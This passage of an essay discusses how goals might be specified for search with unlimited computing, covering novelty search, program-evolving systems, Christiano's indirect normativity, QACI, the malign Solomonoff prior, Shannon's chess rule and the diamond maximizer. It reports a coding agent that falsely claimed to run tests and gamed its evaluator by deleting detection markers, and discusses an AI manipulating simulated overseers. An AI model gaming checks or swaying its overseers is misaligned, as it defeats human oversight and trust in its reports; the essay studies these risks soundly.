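where μ_1 to μ_k are those nearest neighbours. For the mazes, a robot's behaviour is simply the place where it stops, and "dist" is the square of the distance between two such places. Suppose that earlier robots stopped 3, 4 and 5 metres along a corridor, and that k is 2. A robot that stops at 4.5 metres scores 0.25. One that stops at 9 metres scores (16 + 25)/2 = 20.5, even if the goal is just behind the wall at 4.6.

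Lehman and Stanley ran both versions, and in the two enclosed mazes they also tried a third with random scores. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

| Maze | Rewarding novelty | Rewarding closeness | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tried |

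Rewarding closeness to the goal took about three times as many trials as novelty search in the medium maze, and did no better than chance in the hard maze (a later passage of the paper gives 4 successes in 40 runs). Novelty search also worked for a two-legged robot learning to walk. Over 50 runs, its robots travelled 4.04 metres in 15 seconds on average, against 2.88 metres when distance was the score. Its best robot went 13.7 metres, against 6.8.

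These results are striking, but the goal is still needed to decide when to stop the search, even though it no longer guides it. Somebody has to check each robot, and Lehman and Stanley counted a robot as successful if it finished within five units of the goal.

The choice of which behaviour to measure also states part of the problem. Lehman and Stanley recorded where a robot stopped because what matters in a maze is reaching a certain place. The measure can be very crude. When they divided the hard maze into sixteen squares and treated all robots in a square as identical, novelty search took about three times as long but still worked. It can also be very detailed, since recording 200 positions along the way made no significant difference. But when they recorded only a robot's distance from the goal, so that robots in different corners could count as the same, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded.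 Recording how often the robot's wheels turned would presumably have produced robots with a variety of wheel speeds rather than robots that could solve the maze.

The search for new behavior also depends on the maze's walls. When two of them were removed, a robot could always do something new by wandering further into the empty space outside, and hardly any learned to get through the maze. Most practical problems likewise allow many behaviors that are new but don't help solve them.

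### Whether ambitious goals are best ignored

Lehman and Stanley drew a general lesson from their experiments. In *Abandoning Objectives*, they caution readers against concluding that novelty search is "better". *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* makes the bolder claim that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its score helps in finding a way to reach it. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a book for general readers, they argue that great achievements become less likely when people aim for them. Their examples include rock and roll, which grew out of jazz and blues without anyone trying to invent it.

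They got the idea from Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed pictures by choosing the ones they like and letting the computer produce variations. Stanley bred a picture of a car without trying to, and according to an article from the University of Central Florida, where both men worked, almost every attractive picture on the site had a similar history. The researchers then had a program breed pictures automatically towards chosen targets, rewarding resemblance. Stanley calls the results terrible, even after 30,000 generations. The pictures that had led to a skull, for example, didn't look like one. People had picked them because they were interesting for other reasons.

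This experiment shows that resemblance to the target is a bad guide, but it doesn't compare planning and wandering fairly, because the targets were pictures that people had already reached by wandering. If the visitors had started over, they probably wouldn't have bred that particular skull either. The mazes are better evidence, because Lehman and Stanley fixed the goal in advance and novelty search reached it anyway.

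The claim also has apparent counterexamples, such as the 1969 Moon landing, which the United States had announced as a goal in 1961. Stanley and Lehman accept that aiming works for modest goals, and they could say that engineers already had most of the stepping stones by 1961. That may be true, but the claim becomes very hard to test if any goal that people reach on purpose is afterward counted as modest.

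Deception isn't a problem for the owner of Finney's machine. It traps a search that moves by small improvements from one candidate to the next, and her machine searches exhaustively instead. She can use closeness to the goal as the score, because a robot that reaches the goal gets the best possible score. Novelty search saves time when the goal is clear and computing is scarce, but she has unlimited computing and no clear goal.

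Searching without a stated goal could still help the doctor find out what she wants. She could ask for the thousand treatments that differ most in their effects on a simulated patient, without mentioning a cure. At ten a day, she could review them all in a hundred days, and she might find kinds of harm or benefit that she would never have thought to put in a scoring program. But she has to say which effects count as different, and if she isn't careful, most of the treatments will just kill the patient in different ways. Visitors to Picbreeder did this sorting by eye, using taste that the automatic version lacked.

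### Recent systems that evolve programs

Researchers who evolve programs for practical use have mostly continued to score them against an objective. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, language models propose changes to a program, an *evaluator* that the user must supply runs and scores each new version, and the next round builds on the better versions. The system also keeps some weaker programs because they differ from the others, so it still collects stepping stones while pursuing an objective.

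Several similar systems followed. ShinkaEvolve, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, is designed to find good programs with far fewer attempts. TTT-Discover, which appeared in January 2026, also retrains the language model on its own attempts at the problem. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system, a coding agent rewrites its own code. The system keeps an archive of earlier agents to use as starting points, even when they aren't the best.

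| System | Example task | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Multiply two 4 × 4 tables of numbers | Checks that the method is correct and counts its multiplications |
| ShinkaEvolve | Fit 26 circles into a square | Checks that none overlap and adds up their radii |
| TTT-Discover | Speed up code for graphics chips | Checks the output and times the run |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Improve a coding agent | Runs the agent on programming tasks with tests |

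AlphaEvolve found a way to do the multiplication in 48 steps, where a method based on work from 1969 takes 49. People could write the evaluator without knowing the answer, so this is an example of a question much easier to ask than to answer. Google also used the system to improve job scheduling in its data centres. The evaluator for that task was a simulator that replayed past workloads, so the scores were only as good as the simulator and the records.

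The Darwin Gödel Machine relied partly on SWE-bench, whose tests later turned out to contain many faults. Its makers also tried to reduce how often the agents falsely claimed to have run tests. The evaluator used special markers in the agents' logs to detect these claims, and one agent got a high score by removing the markers.

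## Simulating people who state the goal

The doctor could have the machine simulate some sensible people, give them all the time and computing they want, and ask them to work out what her scoring program should contain. She then wouldn't have to hope that evolution produces a creature that shares her concerns.

Nick Bostrom calls this kind of approach *indirect normativity*. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term describes it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance as whatever a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. That is still far from a precise question, since no programmer could write code for "idealized conditions". In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to turn the idea into a definition that a computer could run given enough time.

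### A person, a terminal and a number

The definition has three steps:

1. Someone records what a volunteer sees and how she responds, including scans of her brain. H is the simplest program that matches the recording.
2. H goes into a virtual environment with a terminal, T, which has no limits on memory or speed. The definition shows H the screen, takes whatever H types, works out what T would display next, and repeats.
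3. After as much thought as she needs, the simulated volunteer enters a number between 0 and 1. That number is the utility, U, which an AI then tries to make as high as possible.

So the volunteer gets a machine much like Finney's. Christiano expected her to start by building an extremely pleasant place to work. She could then find company by copying herself, simulating other people, or simulating whole worlds like Earth.

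U is a fixed number with no input, although one reader on LessWrong took it for a function that grades descriptions of the universe. An AI trying to raise U still has a reason to behave well if it understands that the simulated people can use T to run it, watch what it does, and enter 1 if it behaves well and 0 if it doesn't. The owner of an unlimited computer could leave out the AI by running the whole definition herself and asking the simulated people to print a plan or a scoring program instead of a number.

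*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define and very hard to compute. A LessWrong commenter showed that anyone who can't run a definition may learn little from it. The commenter replaced the recording with a cryptographic hash of it (a scrambled fingerprint) and defined H by first trying every possible recording until one has that fingerprint. U stays the same, but an AI on an ordinary computer could no longer work out from the definition even that torture scores badly under U. With unlimited computing, the two versions are equally good, provided that the fingerprint is about as long as the shortest description of the recording.

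Christiano wrote of his proposal, "I don't think it's an adequate solution to the AI control problem". But he thought it was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. When he introduced it on LessWrong in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, he told readers they wouldn't want to run an AI with these values, but said that a precise definition at least lets people state their objections precisely. He later moved to a definition based on people living in the real world with an AI protecting them, partly because hypothetical people very unlike real ones might reach bad conclusions.

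*Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, another LessWrong post, objected that the proposal leaves all the hard work to imaginary people. In the comments, the critic reduced the idea to one line of mock code that called two functions nobody had written, one to model a researcher and one to get the model to solve the problem. The post recommended studying how people really make decisions and then idealizing that process by its own standards.

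This complaint is strong against anyone who plans to use a real computer, but much weaker if computing is unlimited, because a programmer could start writing both functions today. The first is an exhaustive search for the shortest program that matches a recording, and the second is the loop that connects H to T. The proposal therefore does well on the test "Can I write code yet?", though it is less clear that the code would find the volunteer.

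### Whether the shortest program is the person

If the volunteer types 10,000 words, a program can store them in roughly 100,000 bits, print them and then print zeros forever. A model of her mind would presumably take far more bits, so the search would pick the program that stores the text, as it picked the table of test answers. Brain scans help because they contain vastly more data than typing, and a program that models how her brain works could predict much of it.

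Another program could start from the laws of physics, let a universe develop, and read off what happened at her keyboard. This program would contain the real volunteer, but also everything else. To use it as H, somebody has to change what appears on her screen and see how she responds, which requires specifying which part of that universe is her screen. A commenter on the post about outsourcing raised this problem of separating the human from the rest of the world, and thought clever tricks would solve it.

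The search could also pick a program that imitates the volunteer on purpose. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011), published four months before the proposal, discusses the dangers of specifying a human mathematically, including cases where another agent controls the result. Christiano later extended the worry to Solomonoff induction, which also favours short programs. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains the argument.

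Some very short programs describe universes with simple laws, and in some of those universes beings evolve who make plans and gradually gain control of their surroundings. Such a program must also specify an output channel, the part of its universe that it reads as its answer. In Conway's Game of Life, a simulation of cells on a grid, the channel might be one cell sampled at regular intervals. Beings who wanted influence outside their universe could guess which channels a short program would read and take control of them. They would first write out exactly what the volunteer did, so that the program simulating them matched the recording. Once the search chose that program as H, they could enter any goal they liked.

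The argument depends on small differences in program length. In Solomonoff induction, a hostile program that is 20 bits shorter than the honest one gets about a million times its weight, and one that is 20 bits longer gets about a millionth. Under Christiano's rule, which keeps only the simplest program, a one-bit difference decides which program is kept. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either program's length. The honest program may have to specify our laws of physics and the volunteer's place in the universe, while the hostile one has to specify another universe and an output channel, and that universe's inhabitants must also pick this volunteer out of everyone they might imitate.

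*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a good doubt. No ordinary program can carry out exact Solomonoff induction, so beings inside a program can't do it either, or simulate somebody who does. They can't run the owner's limited version either. If she runs every program up to n bits long for t steps, her search takes about 2^n × t steps, while the beings inside any one program have only t. But they may not need to run her search to influence it, since people often reason about Solomonoff induction without running it.

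The owner could choose a t long enough to simulate one brain for the length of the recording but too short to simulate a universe in which life evolves. That would exclude most of the hostile programs. It would also exclude the honest program that starts from physics, so she would need a recording good enough to determine a direct model of the volunteer's brain.

### Replaying the early Earth

Counterfactual Civilization Simulation is a plan that avoids searching for a program. An applicant to a 2024 research programme posted it on LessWrong as an answer to an exercise, which grants unlimited computing, the exact laws of physics and a perfect description of the present world, and asks for a plan to save it. The applicant would really have asked leading alignment researchers what to do, but ruled that out as not serving the purpose of the exercise. The plan asks simulated copies of them instead:

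1. Gather the researchers, and enough other people to sustain a population, in an enclosure with offices, laboratories and farms. Mark the enclosure with a flag.
2. Have the machine find the flag in its model of the world and copy everything in a certain volume below it.
3. Run the Earth backwards about two billion years, to when the air first had enough oxygen, and put the copy there.
4. Run the simulation forwards while the researchers and their descendants build a civilization that knows it is in a simulation and has plenty of time.
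5. Stop when a second enclosure with another agreed flag appears, and read the message inside.

The machine's model, like the doctor's, contains only particles. The flag marks a spot so that the volume below it can be specified without defining a person. It is a grid of chromium and zirconium tiles that spells out a long binary message, perhaps all of Wikipedia. These metals are rare enough that such a pattern would hardly occur naturally.

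But someone still has to define a chromium tile, and the applicant started with quarks. A neutron is a point with exactly two down quarks, one up quark and no other quarks within a neutron's radius, provided that no point that close already counts as a neutron. Protons are defined similarly, and nuclei are groups of protons and neutrons. The machine can then count the atoms of each of the 118 elements in a given volume to get their densities. For each tile, a formula compares these densities with those measured in real tiles and divides each difference by how much real tiles normally vary. The machine looks for the position and orientation that make the total difference smallest.

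The applicant noticed a mistake in the formula seven hours after posting it. The formula added up the differences before removing their signs, so a tile with 5 units too much chromium and 5 units too little iron would have scored 5 − 5 = 0, a perfect match. The definition also ignores quantum physics. It assumes quarks have definite positions, which real quarks don't, so all of it would need rewriting before it applied to the real world.

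After locating the flag, the applicant still had to prevent distant aliens from faking it, choose where on the ancient Earth to put the enclosure, and find a way to detect and read the reply. The simulation also checks that the civilization has survived, stopping with an error message if a hundred years pass with too few radio-frequency photons leaving the atmosphere. This would detect extinction, but not a civilization that had gone mad but still used radio, or a hostile AI that had replaced it.

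None of these tasks requires anyone to define a good future, and a mistake in most of them would probably be easier to notice than a mistake in a list of human values. But the plan assumes a perfect model of the world, which was one of the hardest parts of the doctor's specification.

### Replacing one answer with another

Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, proposed a variant called Question-Answer Counterfactual Intervals (QACI), which needs the simulated person for only a day at a time. An AI generates a large random file, called the question, and sends it to a user's computer. The user thinks about it for a day and sends back another file, called the answer. The AI does nothing until it receives the answer, and from then on its goal depends on what the user would have answered if the question had been a different file.

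The new question could be "What's a utility function that represents human values?" If the user can't settle that in a day, they answer with notes, which become the next question. The next simulated user starts the same day fresh, reads the notes and adds to them. The chain ends when a user answers with an agreed phrase followed by a mathematical definition. A user can also include software in an answer, or request fifty separate chains and a final user to compare their results.

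Each user has an ordinary day in a familiar office, so nobody has to spend a century in a virtual room. The weak point is passing the work from one day to the next. A century takes about 36,500 simulated days. If each day has a 0.01% chance of ruining the notes beyond repair, the chance that the notes survive the whole chain is about 2.6% (0.9999^36,500). Running several chains in parallel would help if their errors were independent, but every chain uses the same person on the same day.

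The random file serves the same purpose as the chromium flag. Even 1,000 random bits have only a 1 in 10^301 chance of matching any given stretch of data by accident. But the user's computer may hold several copies of the file in its memory and on its disk, and the definition has to replace the copy that the user reads. Leake's *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* uses a "carver" function, which splits a world into the file and everything else, and can put a different file in its place. In worlds other than the original one, the function would return meaningless results nearly every time. The hope is that the cases where it works will agree with each other enough to outweigh the meaningless results.

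In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson present a full mathematical version of QACI and believe it has most of the critical details. The early-Earth proposal points out some remaining dangers. QACI still relies on a search that favours simple programs, so the search may find hostile ones. It also simulates the present-day world, where someone might launch a dangerous AI during the user's day. The early-Earth plan selects one world directly, and its inhabitants can put off building AI for as long as they like.

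### Reading values directly from brains

June Ku's MetaEthical AI is closer to what the critic of outsourcing wanted. Ku also assumes unlimited computing and a complete causal model of the world, including the brains in it. For each brain, the program looks for a decision procedure that matches the brain's workings, describes its behaviour briefly and makes the person seem as reasonable as possible. It then works out what people should value from the standards they use to judge their own values, without needing anyone to sit in a virtual room and think.

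The preference for interpretations that make people reasonable is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann believed such a program must contain. It should count against the idea that the tea drinker wants water, since he would then be choosing wrongly every time, but it doesn't obviously settle what the smoker wants.

A questioner in the discussion of *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* preferred Christiano's design because it is more agnostic about what morality is. He doubted that people's fundamental norms determine their moral views, which seem to depend a lot on what earns them status. Some people may want to freeze their views so that reflection can't change them. Christiano's design leaves such questions to the simulated people. This is safer if they are wise, but it means nobody outside the simulation knows what method they will use.

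### Whether the deliberation would go well

One commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation* asked readers to imagine being kidnapped and locked up for life to answer a single moral question. After ten years, the prisoner might be mentally ill or give the wrong answer out of spite, and an accurate simulation would do the same. Christiano replied that the volunteer could make her surroundings pleasant and would have company. But she would then have to design a world and a society by herself while keeping her values from drifting. She might also create an attractive companion and abandon the work. Another commenter thought the task was far too hard for one person.

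She would soon realize that she was in a hypothetical situation, too. Christiano admitted that realizing this would change his own views about the moral importance of hypothetical people. The simulated people might then decide to have the AI serve them instead of us. Even if they were fair, the effect could be large because they could far outnumber us.

Many details of the setup will also affect the result. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* asks whether the model should include hunger. Hungry people think less clearly and are less generous, but someone who had never felt hunger might care less about those who do. The post argues that the proposal replaces the question "what is right and wrong?" with "how long do we run the simulation?", and that people have much less experience with the second. Somebody must also choose the volunteer, and commenters worried about choosing a village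 fool or Hitler.

With unlimited computing, the owner can partly check the result. She can repeat the deliberation with a thousand volunteers, with and without hunger, for a hundred years and for ten thousand, and compare the answers. If almost all of them agree, these details probably mattered little. The same blog post considers this possibility and compares the right answer to a beacon so bright that any traveller would eventually head for it, but its author wouldn't bet the future on that. If the answers differ, the owner has to choose between them, which may require the ethical judgement she was trying to delegate.

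The deliberation also has to end. If the volunteer starts a program that never halts, T never outputs a number. A commenter suggested stopping any program that runs too long, but Christiano wanted her to be able to run arbitrarily long ones. Another suggested giving T an oracle for the halting problem, but then evaluating the definition would require a hypercomputer. A very high limit seems good enough. If the volunteer may run a billion programs of up to 10^1000 steps each, they take at most 10^1009 steps in total, and a limit on her own thinking time ensures that the whole run halts.

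The AI may also influence the simulated people who decide its goal. They run a copy of it to judge it, and it knows this, so it might behave in ways that push them towards a goal that is easy to satisfy. One participant proposed that the simulated people should never look at the AI and should just print their result. Christiano thought they would want to let the AI into the simulation once they understood how to do so safely, because that is how they would control it. This problem mostly disappears for an owner who asks for a printed plan and has no AI to score.

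Threats could also come from imaginary agents. With unlimited computing, the simulated people can study all sorts of these agents, including some who promise to do terrible things unless they get the goal they want. In a discussion titled *An argument against indirect normativity*, a participant agreed that such blackmail is a weakness of the approach. The simulated people could adopt a rule of ignoring threats, but real governments have had mixed success with such rules.

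### The most convincing text

A simulated person can also act as a judge. The doctor could try only ten simulated treatments a day, but the machine can run 10^60 copies of her and have each examine one patient. Her judgement then becomes the scoring program, so she doesn't have to write down what "alive and well" means.

Paul Fitzpatrick's slides *The Omega Device For Computer Scientists* take this idea to its limit. Fitzpatrick first uses unlimited computing to search for an intelligent program, a "proxy" that can stand in for a person. (Among the false starts in designing a test for one, he lists recording a human's "transfer function", the rule that turns inputs into outputs, which is close to Christiano's first step.) The proxy can then deal with informal problems, such as what to write in a card to grandpa. To settle whether P = NP, the procedure is as follows:

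1. Teach the proxy all about complexity theory.
2. Generate every possible string up to size N and arrange them in a binary tree, like the draw of a tennis tournament.
3. Starting at the leaves, have the proxy discard the less convincing string of each pair.
4. Return the one that is left.

There are about 4 × 10^3010 strings of up to 10,000 bits, which is enough for roughly 200 words of English. Most are gibberish and lose at once. But the tournament includes every true argument of that length and every false one, along with every piece of flattery and every trick that could make this particular judge feel certain. If only one string in 10^1000 is a false argument that would fool her, that is still about 4 × 10^2010 of them. The winner has to be convincing, and it has to be true only if nothing false is more convincing. (If the proxy prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the winner also depends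 on where they start in the tree.)

*Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* describes the same danger in a search for a good future. Someone inspects a simulated world that the search has selected. It seems to confirm even their half-formed ideas about a worthwhile life, and the longer they look, the more they feel they are learning about their own values. A truly good world might have that effect, but so might a world that scored well because it persuades inspectors.

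For P versus NP, the doctor could protect herself by accepting only strings that contain a correct formal proof. The judge would then choose the clearest one, and selecting for convincingness would do little harm. Nearly any well-liked card will do, so she could stop after generating a hundred. Searching for a cancer treatment this way is much more dangerous. Among 10^60 treatments, the one that looks best to a doctor may be a drug that makes patients cheerful and hides the tumour from every test she thinks of running. Having the copies each design one treatment and explain it would be safer, because then nobody has searched for whatever impresses her most. But Christiano's volunteer has an unlimited computer of her own, and she could run a tournament like Fitzpatrick's from inside the simulation.

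### Whether the simulated people matter

If an accurate simulation of a person is conscious, these proposals create people in order to use them. An AI on ordinary hardware might only reason roughly about what these people would conclude, as someone might guess what a friend would advise, but the owner of an unlimited computer runs the simulations. She also runs many by accident, because the search for H tries every program up to some length, including damaged versions of the volunteer that match only part of the recording.

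The tournament needs a copy of the judge for each of its nearly 4 × 10^3010 comparisons, and the machine discards every copy afterwards. In the early-Earth plan, the simulation ends when the message arrives, which would kill a whole civilization if its members count morally. The applicant speculated that the simulated people might send scans of their brains with the message so that they could join the better world they had helped to make.

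A commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation* argued that people in the real world wouldn't care about suffering in a simulation, but that the volunteer would, and that no moral person in her position would simulate Earth with all its horrors just to find colleagues. If that is right, the most trustworthy volunteers would refuse some of the methods the proposal offers. Nobody knows whether a simulated person would be conscious. The owner could reduce the possible harm by simulating only people who have agreed to it, giving them good lives, and letting them continue after they answer. People who arise by accident in the search are harder to protect, because the owner doesn't know which programs they are until she has run them.

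### What the owner still has to write

In these proposals, the simulated people supply the human morality that Yudkowsky thought a safe wish needs, so nobody has to put it into words. The full specification is long, because a good enough recording of a brain might run to trillions of bits, but instruments supply nearly all of them. The owner writes only the rules for choosing a person, a setting and an output. The applicant's attempt to define chromium suggests that these rules would take many pages and some corrections, but writing them still seems much easier than writing a complete list of what matters to people.

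The owner still has an objective, which is to do whatever these people decide under these conditions. That objective is only as good as her reasons for trusting them. Simulated oncologists would still need the biopsy of the patient's tumour, even if they had a million years to think. The city residents who couldn't agree on a freeway would also disagree about which of them to simulate.

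## What it shows when a problem is unsolved even with unlimited computing

No real computer could run the early-Earth plan or the search for Christiano's volunteer. Both are attempts at an *unbounded solution*, a program that would solve a problem given unlimited computing. Researchers in *agent foundations*, the study of the basic theory of goal-directed systems, look for unbounded solutions because they think it is informative when nobody can find one.

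Yudkowsky sets out the reasoning in the Alignment Forum's entry on unbounded analysis. Someone who can't solve a problem with unlimited computing can't solve it with a real computer either, since the unlimited machine can run every program that a real one can. He adds that such a person must be confused about the problem itself, because they don't yet know what kind of work a solution would have to do. His main evidence for this comes from the history of chess.

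### Poe and the chess machine

In the 1830s the showman Johann Maelzel exhibited the Turk, a mechanical figure that played chess against members of the public. According to History of Information, Edgar Allan Poe saw it in Richmond, Virginia, and published an essay about it a few weeks later, in April 1836. He correctly argued that a man was hiding inside, and some of his reasons were good. He reported in the Southern Literary Messenger that something stirred below the figure's left shoulder about two seconds before its arm moved. If the opponent took back his move at that moment, the arm stayed still even though Maelzel had done nothing, so somebody inside had to be watching the board.

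Poe also claimed to prove that no machine could play chess. He argued that gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows from the one before. In chess, he said, no particular move has to follow from a position, and even if the machine's own moves did, its opponent's free choices would upset them. Arbital's *Mechanical Turk (example)* credits Poe with noticing that chess is hard to compute because the possible moves multiply so quickly. But he was wrong that the opponent's freedom matters, because a machine doesn't have to know what its opponent will do if it has a reply ready for every possible move.

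### Shannon's rule

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, explained how a machine could find those replies. It works backwards from the end, as in the game with ten matches, and gives every position P a value V(P):

- If the game is over, V(P) is 1 if White has won, 0 if it is a draw and −1 if Black has won.
- If it is White's turn, V(P) is the largest value among the positions White can move to.
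- If it is Black's turn, V(P) is the smallest value among the positions Black can move to.

White then always moves to a position with the largest value, and Black to one with the smallest. This works only if every game ends, and Shannon relied on the rule that a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. The 16 pawns can make at most 96 moves between them, and there can be at most 30 captures, so no game can last more than 127 × 50 = 6,350 moves.

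Shannon imagined two players who could do all this in their heads. They sit down, draw for colours and look at the pieces, and then either one resigns or they agree to a draw.

On a real computer the rule is useless. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black give about 1,000 possibilities, and 40 such pairs give 10^120. Shannon wrote that a machine calculating one of these variations per microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move. (He was being generous, since his figures give about 3 × 10^106 years.)

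Poe also argued that a true machine "would always win", because a principle good enough to win one game could be extended to win them all. Shannon replied that a machine that wins occasionally is much easier to design than one that always wins. He was right about real machines. With unlimited computing, though, Poe's idea is close to the truth, because a single rule can play every game perfectly, although it can't force a win from a drawn position.

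### What was still missing for 47 years

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. Shannon had already seen that a practical program would have to stop searching after a few moves and estimate how good the resulting positions were. His rough formula gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small adjustments for things like weak pawns.

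In his example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. If Black replies as well as possible, White's moves lead to estimates of +1, −7 and −6, so White chooses the first. But the estimates make sense only in quiet positions. If the search stops just after White has captured a queen, White seems to be far ahead, even though Black is about to capture White's queen in return.

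Later programmers added a technique called alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that can't affect the result. Suppose the program has calculated that White's first option guarantees +1, and then finds a reply to the second option that leads to −7. It can reject the second option without checking the other two replies. If it can also reject the third option after one reply, it examines only five of the nine positions. When every position allows 30 moves and the program searches six moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, pruning can reduce the number of final positions it examines from 729 million to about 54,000.

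Pruning never changes the chosen move's value, so someone with an unlimited computer would have had no reason to invent it or the estimates. People therefore learned very little from the unbounded solution about some of the hardest work ahead, and much of the remaining progress came from faster hardware. However, Deep Blue still searched a tree of moves and passed values back up it as Shannon had described, and pruning requires such a tree.

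Yudkowsky thinks Shannon had an easier time than Poe mainly because Church and Turing had worked out the nature of computation in between. But Poe may not have needed their work. Shannon also described a "dictionary" that lists the correct move for each of roughly 10^43 chess positions. Poe knew that Charles Babbage had designed a machine to calculate tables, and the idea of a table like Shannon's would have been enough to refute Poe's proof.

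### A machine that makes diamond

Chess was a problem with exact rules and a known goal. Yudkowsky's contrasting example also seems to have an exact goal, which is to make as much diamond as possible. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and counts how long they stay that way. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, however many neutrons it has. (A reader of an earlier version asked "Shouldn't this be four?", and the author corrected it.)

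If the owner of an unlimited computer knew the exact laws of physics and the state of the world, and the computer were safely outside that world, she could write a program today to make as much diamond as possible. It would search exhaustively through commands for its robotic factories and score them by the amount of diamond that resulted. But in the diamond problem, she doesn't know the laws. The machine has to learn what the world is made of from its cameras and other sensors, and its goal has to keep the same meaning as it learns.

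Hutter's AIXI can do the learning, but it considers every program that predicts its sensor data, and nobody has a general rule for identifying what represents diamonds in an arbitrary program. One of these programs may model every atom in the world in a format that AIXI's owner can't recognize. She can read the predicted camera signal, but if she gives the machine a goal of seeing diamonds, it can just put pictures of diamonds in front of its camera.

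*Ontology identification* examines this difficulty using a machine whose only hypotheses are worlds made of indivisible atoms. Suppose its model records each atom as a number, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. Carbon is 6 and hydrogen is 1, so a 6 followed by four 6s counts as diamond, and a 6 followed by four 1s is methane. The goal of making diamond then takes only a few lines of code, and it would have seemed sensible in 1900.

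Then the machine's experiments reveal nuclei and quantum effects. None of its hypotheses contains a nucleus, so it can't conclude that atoms have parts. The simplest explanation it can still consider is that its camera is connected to a gigantic computer, made of indivisible atoms, that simulates quantum physics. It would then treat real diamonds as part of the simulation and not count them. The machine would try to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary world outside the simulation, and it isn't clear what it would do to our world.

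A person would decide that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons and some electrons all along. The entry calls this step *utility rebinding* and says nobody has even a candidate formula for it. Writing the goal in terms of today's physics would avoid this particular failure, but physicists have known about quantum fields for only about a century and may find something more fundamental.

Rebinding can also require a judgement about what matters. A designer who didn't know about neutrons couldn't have said whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, should count. *Ontology identification* compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person after people have come to describe minds as collections of abilities and found that chimpanzees have some of those abilities. The machine could ask its programmers, but if its goal describes them as people made of indivisible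 atoms, it has to solve the same problem to identify the programmers.

Another idea is to allow only hypotheses that specify what causes what, and to define diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. That might work for a jeweller's photographs, but something else could cause the pictures, such as the kind of hostile program that might impersonate Christiano's volunteer.

A computer inside the world would face further problems, such as predicting what happens if it damages itself. Arbital's "unreflective" version of the diamond problem removes these and is still unsolved. In *MIRI's Approach*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of this work took place, imagines giving the diamond goal to someone with a computer the size of Jupiter. He uses this example to argue that researchers couldn't yet build a beneficial AI even by brute force.

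The example shows that complicated human values aren't the only obstacle to giving a machine a goal. It also seems fair to call us confused, since nobody can say in general what makes something in an unfamiliar theory count as diamond. It is less clear that anyone needs a general answer. Jewellers went on selling diamonds after Ernest Rutherford discovered the nucleus in 1911. They didn't need a formula for rebinding "diamond" to the new theory of the atom, because they could point to the stones.

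### Whether removing limits can make a problem harder

A doctor may be unable to write a program to cure her patient because she lacks data, such as a biopsy, rather than because she is confused about the problem. Wentworth avoids this ambiguity by assuming unlimited data as well as unlimited computing.

He argues that removing the limits on computing can't make a problem harder, because any solution that works within them still works without them. If nobody knows how to solve the problem even then, it is a good candidate for the hard part. He is right to say only "candidate", because people can overlook easy solutions. The rule for perfect chess takes three lines, but nobody wrote it down for more than a century after Poe's essay.

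In the comments, John Maxwell pointed out that some failures don't occur with existing methods but may appear with unlimited data and computing. His example was that Solomonoff induction could give hostile programs too much weight. Since nobody expects to run Solomonoff induction, he was unsure how much to worry. He thought it depended on whether every method would fail this way if scaled up, or only this idealized one.

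Wentworth agreed that trouble with one method that needs unlimited computing doesn't show that a problem is hard. Unlimited computing lets people use Solomonoff induction but doesn't require them to. If another method avoids the trouble, the problem is easy with unlimited computing too. He added that if a problem seems harder with unlimited computing than with limited computing, somebody has made a mistake.

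This answer is right as long as only the person solving the problem gets the extra computing. Suppose the problem is to send a credit card number over the internet without anyone else reading it. Much of the encryption used for this relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Eavesdroppers with unlimited computing could factor the numbers and read the message, so removing the limit for everyone would make the problem harder. Safety problems can be like this when the system people want to control also gains from the extra computing. Wentworth's argument then applies only if people can choose to build a less powerful system.

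Another commenter, Donald Hobson, gave a different reason for starting with the unlimited case. He argued that efficient methods often resemble a simpler method that ignores limits on computing. The simpler method is usually easier to find, so it is a good starting point for finding the efficient one.

### Solutions that teach very little

Sorting doesn't fit Hobson's pattern well, because the slow method of trying every order doesn't suggest the faster method of splitting the list. The slow method tries orders until it finds one in which no number is smaller than the number before it. Twenty numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 orders. Merge sort, a standard method, splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and then repeatedly takes the smaller of the two numbers at the front of the halves. It sorts twenty numbers with at most 69 comparisons.

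The wasteful program does show that its author knows what "sorted" means. An unbounded solution to this kind of problem doesn't have to show more than that, because anyone with a complete specification can produce one by adding exhaustive search. So Yudkowsky's inference amounts to claiming that someone who can't write the specification doesn't understand the problem well enough.

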